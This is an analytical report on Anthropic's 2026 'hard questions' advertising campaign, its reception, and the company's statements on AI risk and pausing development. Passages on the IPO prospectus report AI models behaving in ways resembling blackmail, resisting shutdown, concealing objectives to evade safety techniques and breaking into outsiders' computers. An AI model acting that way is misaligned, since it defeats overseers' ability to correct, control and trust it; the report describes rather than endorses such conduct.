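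Pew's figures fit the Public Record much better. Both show more public worry about AI than its promoters would like, and TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports a similar result from a Pew release in August, when 52% of adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI. The Pew and Anthropic surveys do seem to disagree about speed, since 63% told Pew that AI was moving too fast while only 27% in Anthropic's survey chose slowing it down. But Anthropic's respondents could choose only three remedies, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want legal liability first. Pew's number is the better guide to how many viewers would have had some sympathy with the question about the brakes.

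*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) found that their concern was rising and that jobs were a particular worry. Yet in the Public Record, the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were disproportionately young, and they worried less than average about every harm. Anthropic suggested that these people might show where mainstream opinion is heading. Pew's results are a reason to doubt this, because young adults have so far grown more worried as chatbot use has spread.

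*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 American adults conducted between 22 and 28 June. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI being part of tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable, and people were split over whether it would make patients healthier. This does not contradict the finding that cures were the most popular hope, with 48% putting them among their top hopes. A patient may be glad of a drug that AI helped to discover and still want a human doctor to read the scan. But Kamille's question is about diagnosis, so many viewers may not have heard it as hopeful.

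Anthropic later compared the public's expectations with those of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of American workers said the same of their own jobs. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff, questioned in August 2026. It also reports that when the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030 and the median staff member's implied 17.1%, compared with normal growth of 2 or 3%.

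In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff therefore seem to reason about jobs as the public does, but expect much more capable AI. If so, a frank answer from them to the film's question about work would probably be more alarming than what most viewers believed. The survey cannot show who is right. The staff see new models early, but much of their work is programming, which AI does unusually well, and they have a financial interest in AI's success.

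### The promise by December 2026

A search in early December 2026, five months after the announcement, found no public tracker listing people's questions and what Anthropic has done about each. It also found no figures for how many questions people have sent, how many Anthropic has answered, or how fully it answered them. Anthropic may have replied to some people privately. In the second week of November, the newest entries on Anthropic's *Announcements* page were about its share sale, two new models and its science partnerships, and none followed up on the hard questions.

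The nearest thing to the promised record is Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, a web page from October 2026 that accompanies a longer document. Anthropic organises its work there under five "pillars", each describing a success it hopes for: the technical problems of AI safety are solved, safe practice is universal and backed by law, AI strengthens democracy and global stability, AI expands prosperity, and everyone shares the benefits. Anthropic says it plans to add to the record over time. The page is organised around the company's own goals, and someone who had sent in a question could not use it to find out what had happened to that question.

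Anthropic plans to publish a report like its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith" and that it owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". The report then assesses each pillar and closes with a section from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some of Amodei's examples relate to the hope for cures. Claude has designed protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Designing them is an early step in developing a drug and usually takes a specialist weeks or months for each target. Claude has also cut the time the World Health Organization's Africa office needs to write its report on an Ebola outbreak from up to a day to under an hour.

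Anthropic can fairly call this public reporting of specific actions, so it has kept part of its promise. The initiative was unusual because it was meant to link those actions to questions from the public, and there is no visible sign of that link.

Anthropic already keeps a stricter kind of record in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which lists goals the company has completed or changed, with their original wording, target dates and outcomes. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, by 1 January 2027. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results. Anthropic judges its own success, but readers can see what it said it would do and by when. A similar page for the twenty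 most common questions from the public would take little work, and it would be a good reply to anyone who suspects that the initiative is mostly about the company's image.

On jobs, the public's leading fear, Anthropic has taken a large step outside the initiative. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), it committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic lists disruption to workers among the problems the fund might tackle. It had already committed a separate $200 million to studying and addressing that problem. It says that "bolder approaches may be needed" and that the fund might explore options such as direct payments to specific groups of people. This commits real money, but Anthropic wholly owns the fund and has not said how much of it will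 go to workers.

Anthropic's leaders have also answered some hard questions in public. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the company's recent failings on X, and Dario Amodei replied at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Amodei defends the company's overall record but agrees that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, including a letter to Congress that had played down incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' computers. Mowshowitz, a commentator who is often critical of Anthropic, called it "amazingly great" that Amodei had answered directly and with substance. The July announcement had led people to expect this kind of exchange, but Calvin got it by criticising the company on social media.

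## How viewers, rivals and the press reacted

The advertising trade press wrote about the film first and saw nothing scandalous in it. Ad Age's *Anthropic invites the hard questions about AI in latest Claude campaign* (2026) came out on 9 July, the day of the announcement, and Adweek's *Anthropic Confronts the Hard Questions About AI Responsibility* (2026) followed on 10 July. Both headlines present Anthropic as facing up to the public's questions, much as the company had presented itself.

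Hall, also writing on 10 July, called the film "pretty captivating" and gave it 8 on her site's creative scale. She had more doubts about the initiative. She compared inviting the public's questions to opening a giant newspaper comments section, and thought some of the questions were bound to be obscene. She joked that Mother might have signed up for the longest-running campaign in history, unless people tired of thinking about AI and surrendered to whatever the technology companies gave them. Her review doesn't mention the burning house or the gravestones.

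The reaction turned critical after the film appeared on television that weekend. Landymore says criticism came quickly, but the posts that journalists later quoted date from Monday evening, 13 July. At about 8.20pm New York time, Sam Altman wrote on X, "i thought this was satire". About forty minutes later, a user called i_zzzzzz posted the joke about 300 American gravestones. Landymore's links to the two posts show their order, because the long number in an X link encodes the time of posting.

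This order matters a little because the press reversed it. Landymore describes the mockery and then adds that "even" Altman joined in, and the Free Press Journal describes Altman jumping into a conversation among ordinary users. People were probably complaining before Monday evening. But Altman is one of the best-known people in AI, and many later commenters may have watched the film because of his post, already expecting something ridiculous.

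Altman may not have meant the remark literally. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, writes that Altman really mistook the film for a parody, while the Free Press Journal took the post as a joke. The post was better judged than his reply to the Super Bowl ads in February, a long complaint about dishonesty that brought Anthropic's campaign more attention. This time he wrote only five words, which gave Anthropic nothing to rebut. The post is weak evidence about the film because Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and TechRadar reminded its readers that he is "not the most neutral of observers".

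On Tuesday morning another X user, tekbog, posted the film with the comment "I think the questions on everyone's mind is, can Anthropic be trusted?" Landymore's article appeared that afternoon under a headline about AI killing us all. Its link for the new commercial goes to tekbog's post, so readers who followed it saw the film with that critical comment attached.

Headlines also made the reception look worse than it was. TechRadar's headline describes the film as "getting widely blasted", but the article reports "a mix of opinion" with plenty of praise. The Free Press Journal writes near the top that the film stirred debate "rather than drawing praise", but near the end that some viewers appreciated its message.

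### What people disliked

The Free Press Journal reported that most of the online criticism was about the film's mood. Viewers called it unsettling and bleak, and some felt it went beyond thought-provoking and was needlessly grim. TechRadar found the same complaint in the YouTube comments, where people called the film "pretty horrifying" and "dystopian marketing slop".

Anthropic had some warning that viewers might find the advertisement depressing, because one of iSpot's test viewers had said the same of the much gentler Keep Thinking film. A film about people's fears was unlikely to be cheerful, but the voices already expressed those fears, and the makers chose how far the pictures should go beyond them. The person who asks about the brakes, for instance, doesn't mention death. Some of the Free Press Journal's critics objected to this pairing of voices and pictures.

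The cemetery shot also drew complaints. The Free Press Journal reports that several people asked why the tombstones were there. In the post that put the objection best, i_zzzzzz imitated somebody at Anthropic explaining in complete seriousness that, to raise the question of stopping "a dangerously powerful superintelligence", they show the gravestones for half a second. The joke, which hardly exaggerates, mocks how little time the film gives such a large subject and its use of dead Americans as a visual aid.

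That second point is more serious if the graves belong to soldiers. Gioino thought the image resembled a national cemetery, and a bereaved family might understandably resent a technology company using one to make a point about its own industry. However, Gioino, Landymore and the Free Press Journal don't quote any veterans or relatives of people who died in war. In their accounts, most of the people who objected were X users. Landymore was bothered by the suggestion that AI could kill everyone, which an image of an ordinary churchyard would also have conveyed.

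Complaints from football fans that the film spoiled the match are harder to find. Landymore mentions the quarter-final and the criticism in the same sentence but quotes nobody who was watching the game. Gioino, a news editor at *Fortune*, made the fullest version of the complaint six weeks later, but about the general public rather than football fans in particular. She argues that Anthropic's talk of danger works on engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who hear it as diligence. She writes that a general audience, however, came away from the film thinking that all AI companies, including Anthropic, were bringing about a dystopian future.

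Gioino compares Anthropic with the airlines. Citing research by the historian Richard Popp, she writes that by the 1930s airlines had an unwritten rule against advertisements showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, since any of these might make a reader think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security while terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn said the industry permanently stopped using the word "safe" after that.

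The comparison is useful for deciding whether to show graves, but less useful as advice to say nothing about danger. Someone looking at a picture of a beach is probably not thinking about plane crashes, so an airline gains by not mentioning them. Most Americans already thought that AI was advancing too quickly, so silence from an AI company might have looked evasive. Lockerbie was also a disaster that no slogan could have prevented or excused. Gioino offers no evidence of what the general audience remembered.

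Serious subjects can also suit a World Cup audience. Creative Salon's *work of the week 16th july 2026* (2026) lists campaigns from the same days. Many are predictable, such as Tesco putting wooden fixtures around its Wembley store so that customers could touch wood before England's semi-final. But the British Heart Foundation was using the tournament's three-minute drinks breaks to raise money and awareness, under the title "Three Minutes to Kill", and two domestic abuse charities were publishing a live measure of how abuse rises after matches. These campaigns are at least as grim as anything in Anthropic's film. Unlike the film, both start from something in the football, so viewers can see at once why they are running during a tournament.

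A Nike advertisement opens by admitting that Americans doubt their own football team and then argues with them, which is close to what Anthropic was trying to do with doubts about AI. MarketCast's *July 2026 Top Ads* (2026) includes it among the month's most successful advertisements. Opening with the audience's doubts about football can evidently work during a World Cup, though the same may not be true of doubts about AI.

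The remaining complaint was that Anthropic did not realise how it sounded. Altman's remark was an example, as was tekbog's, which turned the film's first question back on the company. One YouTube commenter told Anthropic that "keep thinking" was an odd slogan for a technology that generally makes people think less. This criticism was stronger than the commenter may have realised, since many people in Anthropic's own survey had the same worry. An Instagram commenter wrote that "the gloom and doom from the first half is Claude's business model" and that the hopeful second half was there to dupe people.

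Jeff Beer, who quoted the Instagram comment in Fast Company Middle East, thought the film's questions were good ones for anybody to ask. But he said hearing them from one of the companies pushing AI forward "at breakneck speed" felt "a bit rich for many". He did not think the hostility was really about the film.

Mother could easily have cut the cemetery shot. A gentler edit would have satisfied most of the people who found the film grim, but it would not have helped much with those who objected to an AI company asking whether AI can be trusted.

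### Who liked it

Other commenters on the same YouTube video called the film "profoundly beautiful", "great" and "thought-provoking", and one called it "the greatest commercial I've ever seen". TechRadar doesn't count the comments on either side, but it notes that quite a few people ignored the film and asked for more access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's newest model at the time. Those people were following Anthropic's products closely, which suggests that existing customers were overrepresented in the comments, and some of the praise may have come from them. Anthropic left the comments open, as TechRadar noticed, and deserves a little credit for that.

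The Free Press Journal says some viewers appreciated the film's message, while others felt that the heavy imagery overshadowed the point Anthropic was trying to make. It doesn't quote anyone from either group or say how large either group was.

Writers on marketing were kinder, and ContentGrip gave the most developed defence. It argued that people already feel AI is moving faster than society can understand it, so a company that opens with a cheerful promise seems to be dodging the subject. "A question can feel more honest than a claim," it wrote. In its view, starting with the audience's worries shows that Anthropic has heard them, and lets the company turn to what AI might be good for without telling people they were wrong to worry.

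Few respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies, which supports the premise. But this doesn't show that questions from such a company will earn more trust than promises would, and ContentGrip cites no viewers who reacted that way. Tekbog responded by turning a question back on Anthropic. ContentGrip itself warns that a company that advertises its own thoughtfulness makes every later inconsistency easier to criticise. It describes the film as a promise "with operational consequences", so its approval depends partly on what Anthropic does next. ContentGrip's publisher also sells content marketing to companies, which gives it a reason to think that a well-chosen message can solve a problem of trust.

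STALKR, the firm that found many of the pictures, said on 14 July that the advertisement had received "widespread acclaim". It cited features in the trade titles Little Black Book and Shots, first place in Ad Age's list of the top five creative campaigns, and an article in *The Atlantic*. STALKR was promoting its own work, and the Ad Age ranking is its strongest evidence of acclaim. It says only that *The Atlantic* examined the commercial and its message, which does not show that the magazine admired either.

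Two days later Creative Salon listed the film first of fifteen in its selection of the week's best work, though it does not say the list is ranked. Its short description praises the campaign for listening to people's hopes and concerns and for Anthropic's plan to track its progress openly, so the approval is at least partly for the initiative rather than for what appears on screen.

The advertising trade's approval is evidence that the film was well made, but poor evidence that the public liked it. In February, marketing specialists admired Claude's Super Bowl ad, while *USA Today*'s panel of viewers rated it poorly. Specialists tend to reward a brand for standing out, as a film with a burning house and a graveyard does, but ordinary viewers have no reason to care about that.

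### The missing measurements

Nobody appears to have published a poll about the film, an ad-testing score, television audience figures or any effect on sales. A search for scores from the ad-testing companies System1, iSpot, DAIVID and Zappi found nothing. iSpot had tested the first Keep Thinking film in some detail. A similar test of this one would have shown how many viewers remembered the gravestones, how many remembered the hopeful half, and how many knew whose advertisement it was.

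MarketCast's review of July advertising doesn't mention Claude, which is weak evidence of how the film did with viewers. The company scores an ad by the share of viewers who remember both its content and its brand. McDonald's scored 27 points with a World Cup ad in which the American player Christian Pulisic puts chips inside his burger, Nike scored 17 and the betting company FanDuel 14. The review discusses only a selection of successful ads, so the film may have done respectably and still been left out. It is also possible that MarketCast didn't test it.

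The new film might score low on that measure. Fewer than half of the viewers in iSpot's 2025 test could recall the brand behind the first Keep Thinking film, which was about using Claude to solve problems, and the new 90-second film is about AI in general. Nobody has tested this, but viewers could easily have remembered the graves and forgotten the company, which would fit Gioino's fear that the film damaged the image of the whole industry.

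Mother London's *Anthropic* credits the agency's previous campaign, the Super Bowl ads, with more than 2,100 news stories, a sevenfold surge in searches for Claude and a rise from 41st to 7th in the app store. It also reports 94% "positive/neutral sentiment". That figure is less favorable than it sounds, because a post that merely mentions an advertisement counts as neutral. No comparable list for the July film has turned up, but this proves little about how the film performed. Agencies publish such figures when they are flattering, but Mother may simply not have updated its page.

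Landymore calls the gravestones post viral but doesn't say how many people saw it, and neither he nor TechRadar gives a YouTube view count for the film. Even a high count would be hard to interpret, because it could reflect admiration, paid promotion or people coming to see what Altman was laughing at. Downloads of Claude would be easier to interpret. They rose after the Super Bowl ad even though the public panel had disliked it, so a hostile week on X doesn't show whether the July ad succeeded commercially. No download figures tied to the July broadcast have been published.

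The remaining evidence consists of comments from people who chose to make them. Many of the people who discuss AI on X work in technology, already have opinions about Anthropic and enjoy jokes at its expense. YouTube commenters had to find the film or click on it. The record contains almost nothing from the people Anthropic paid to reach, who saw the film during a break in the football. Most of them probably didn't mention it to anyone except the people they were watching with.

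Gioino cites two later opinion polls, but neither asked about the film, so they can't show how viewers reacted to it. In a Gallup survey, nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up sharply from the previous year. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. One advertisement among a year's worth of news about layoffs and data centres is unlikely to have moved these figures noticeably in either direction.

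### What Anthropic and Mother said in reply

Neither Anthropic nor Mother answered Beer's request for comment before his article appeared. Neither company appears to have publicly explained the cemetery shot since.

The closest thing to a reply is a long August post by Dario Amodei, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced in part on 16 August. Amodei agreed that the public views AI negatively but denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause. He blamed a much older distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He did not think that "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin", which some people had urged Anthropic to run, would win back trust.

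Amodei doesn't mention the film, but the passage helps explain why Anthropic might approve one that opens with a house on fire. It fits the film's hopeful second half less well. Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer is by now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", that most people find it deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." In the film, a speaker thinks that AI might "cure some great things". The speaker is a member of the public and says "maybe", which is more modest than a company's promise, but Anthropic chose the line and paid to broadcast it.

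## Whether the film says AI could kill everyone, and whether Anthropic believes it

Landymore wrote that by cutting from the question about the brakes to headstones in a cemetery, "Anthropic is clearly acknowledging the fear that AI could kill us all." The headline contains the stronger claim that the ad "implies" AI could do so. A company can acknowledge a fear without endorsing it, as a vaccine maker does when it discusses worries about side effects.

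### What the gravestones suggest

The film's words give the extinction reading little support. None of the lines reviewers quoted mentions extinction or death. The speaker who asks about the brakes comes closest, but says only that somebody might need to stop. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention extinction either, although one of its sample questions is whether AI makes the world "a more dangerous place". The extinction reading therefore depends on a single picture that was on screen for perhaps half a second.

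The cemetery comes straight after a question about brakes, so even a viewer who knows nothing about AI can work out that people may die if nobody brakes. Mother and STALKR can hardly have missed this. The picture could still be there purely for mood, since the burning house and the person asleep in the street are also grim, and neither illustrates any particular claim about AI.

The graves could also stand for people killed in war or by criminals using AI. The stones look military, and Anthropic lists misuse among its worries, so this reading fits the announcement better than extinction does. It fits the spoken question less well, because people who talk about putting the brakes on AI usually mean slowing or stopping its development, and they are usually thinking of the systems themselves getting out of control.

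A cemetery is also an odd picture of extinction, because it requires survivors to bury the dead and maintain the grounds. This shouldn't count for too much, since no photograph of human extinction exists. Still, the shot literally shows death on a large scale in a society that carried on afterwards.

The film most likely means that a lot of people could die if nobody can stop AI, but it doesn't specify how many, or how. Landymore and the X user who joked about the 300 gravestones both follow the argument about AI, and both immediately took the film to mean everyone. Somebody waiting for the football to resume might have thought of a war, or of nothing in particular. "Kill us all" is a fair inference, but it depends heavily on knowing who made the film.

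### What the prospectus says

Anthropic has written about the subject more directly for investors. On 29 September, nearly twelve weeks after the film came out, AFP's *Anthropic warns of 'existential' AI risks in IPO filing* (2026) relayed a report that the company's then-confidential prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". The report relied on people who knew the document, which Anthropic made public on 26 October.

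ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop and run them without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse, copy or weaponise such systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

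Some coverage made this sound more like a confession than it was. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) described a warning that the company's "own technology could put humanity at risk", and ABC News wrote of a risk from Anthropic's models. Anthropic's sentence is about advanced AI in general, and doesn't single out Claude or commit the company to the view that the concerns are right. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complained instead that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

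The law partly explains this. Shareholders who lose money can sue if a company left a serious risk out of its prospectus, while adding another warning has almost no downside. Lawyers therefore list even remote dangers and rarely attach probabilities to them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy, so the regulator does not vouch for the listed risks.

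Anthropic's list of risks is long, but length is a poor measure of alarm. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports 93 pages of risks out of 335 for Anthropic, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills reports 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. The list from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, runs to 50,400 words, though quantum computers are not generally considered a threat to humanity.

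More importantly, a prospectus is written for investors. It covers what might happen to the shares, and Anthropic describes even very grave dangers as things that "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company says little there about the risks to everyone else.

Legal caution can't explain everything, however. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in a share offering. In other passages, Anthropic speaks for itself instead of reporting other people's concerns. It warns investors of a risk that AI systems will take "harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because their goals differ from people's, because somebody specified an objective badly, or because the systems act to preserve themselves.

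According to Mills, Anthropic says in the document that AI models, including its own, have already behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have got better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company thinks this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Claude also does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect its misalignment. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

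These passages are better evidence of what worries Anthropic than the famous sentence is, because they describe particular ways control could fail. They show that the company takes the possibility seriously enough to mention it in a document for which it is legally liable, but not how likely it thinks extinction is.

The warning did not deter investors. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November, 17% above the offer price. The buyers may still have believed the warning. Human extinction would wipe out every other investment as well, so believing in the danger gave them no financial reason to buy a different company's shares.

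### What Amodei and his staff say

Nolan reports that Dario Amodei puts his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, at between 10% and 25%. Nolan defines the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but when Amodei gave that range in an October 2023 podcast interview, he was talking more broadly about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. At an Axios event in September 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance that everyone dies, because a collapse of civilisation or a permanent AI-run dictatorship would presumably count in either case.

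Amodei also does not think that disaster is the most likely outcome. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026, he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" and writes that he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. This is consistent with his estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe, and close to the mood of the film.

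By September 2026 Amodei sounded more urgent. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as expecting the capabilities of Anthropic's systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

A resignation had just put the subject on the front pages. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and self-improving superintelligence would help build its own successors. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026)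 says more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Coxon also warned that some people in the industry think AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and said this was no "marketing stunt".

Coxon's argument was narrower than the slogan. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers who can see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

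Coxon had spent three years at the two companies, but only four months at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. His account is therefore better evidence of what AI researchers say to each other than of what Anthropic's leaders plan.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, is harder to discount. Within a day he replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and that its current work might not produce one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he qualified this by saying the risk from current systems is low.

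Unlike Amodei's figures, Hubinger's is explicitly about everyone dying. Some people made it sound more imminent than he had. The software blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that Hubinger had predicted these odds for "this decade", which would mean by about 2030, but Hubinger's ten years run until 2036. The same post quotes Amodei as saying of the resignation, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

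Hubinger's "we" is vague. He was posting on his own account, and Anthropic has never published an official probability of extinction. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so agreement among its staff is weak evidence that the worry is correct, though much better evidence that it is sincere. An employee who wanted to flatter the company would not tell the public, weeks before a record share sale, that Anthropic has no plan for its most important problem.

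### The case that the risk is negligible or unproven

AP mentions sceptics who regard talk of extinction as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. That argument is about motives, but a company can have a selfish reason for saying something true. The sceptics' argument about evidence is better.

Hubinger's 10% is, as Stanciuc notes, a personal estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a kind of bridge will fail because many such bridges exist and some have fallen down. But no AI has ever caused a species to go extinct, and no accepted theory predicts when one would, so a colleague with the same information could say 1% or 50% and nobody could show that either was wrong. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued for this reason that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

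Killing everyone would also be extremely difficult. An AI system would have to escape human control, stay free while governments and companies fought back, and find a physical way to reach people on remote islands and in Antarctic research stations. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could kill billions of people and still leave survivors. The incidents of 2026 fall far short of this. Four of Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests, but Mills reports that the company found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

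People with good forecasting records have tended to side with the sceptics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster", someone chosen for accurate past predictions, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%. The median AI specialist said 3%. However, the tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, and the participants badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

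This is a strong argument against treating 10% as a measurement, but a much weaker one for treating the risk as zero. Calling extinction negligible requires confidence that systems more capable than any that exist will fail at one or more of those steps, and there is no track record for that prediction either. Axios points out that the companies' researchers see new models weeks before the public does. That gives them a real advantage in judging how quickly AI is improving, but not much of one in judging whether it would kill people. It is fair to call the risk unproven, but nobody knows enough to call it negligible, and even a 1% risk would make it reasonable to ask about the brakes.

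### Whether the critics found anything hidden

Hubinger's post and the prospectus came out after the film, so nobody could have cited them in July, but by then Amodei had been publicly giving double-digit odds of catastrophe for almost three years. If anything, the film states the risk less directly than he had. Its audience was new, though, since few people watching a World Cup quarter-final would have listened to the podcast or read the essay.

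The critics would have had a stronger case against the announcement, which omits a danger that Anthropic's chief executive and head of alignment research take very seriously.

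## The question about the brakes and the answers given since

A proper answer to the film's question, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", would name somebody who can stop an AI company and explain when they would do it. When the film came out, the people running Anthropic most clearly had that power over it.

### Who could stop Anthropic

Anthropic's managers work under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that the company wrote itself. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July, the day before the film's release. No newer version had been found by early December.

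According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with narrower ones that depend on what competitors do. It explained that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

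The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the speed of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

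The two commitments don't cover the case that worries many people most, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and its rivals would not all be careful. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its judgement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They can also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

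The Trust has more power in a close race than this suggests. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because competitors' models make the danger unavoidable anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report in which Anthropic assesses the risk. The Trust can therefore block the excuse a company in a race is most likely to use, though Anthropic's managers presumably judge when they are relying on it. The Trust can also demand an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

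The policy doesn't let the Trust order a halt on its own initiative. The Trust's other important power is to choose members of Anthropic's board, who could in principle replace the chief executive. That might change the company's direction over months, but it would be a slow way to stop a training run that was going wrong.

Governments have limited power over AI development. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but these mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but that wouldn't stop the company from training the model in America.

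On 10 June, a month before the film, Anthropic called on Congress to pass a stronger law that would require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations, and only at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for regulatory authority "with teeth". Congress had not enacted the proposal by December.

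### The June statement on pausing

On 4 June, five weeks before the film, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. They discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They wrote that the world would benefit from having a way "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (work on the most advanced models), so that society and alignment research could catch up.

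Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that others could verify. These conditions are demanding because several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Checking compliance with a pause would be hard because, as Favaro and Clark point out, a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and computer chips have many other uses. A company that cheated could also come out of the pause in the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that countries can solve such problems. But they add that such arrangements took decades to build, and that there will not be that much time with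 AI.

The statement is therefore a proposal with a conditional forecast. Anthropic wrote "we expect" before saying that it "would" pause if the others did, and the pause depends on a system of checks that nobody has built. Anthropic promised to research such a system and to organise discussions about it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* shows that some outsiders also doubted the premise.

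Fast Company Middle East's review of the film quoted the sentence about having the option to pause. A viewer who followed that up would have found Anthropic's answer to its own question about the brakes, which was, in effect, "all of us together, once we can check on each other".

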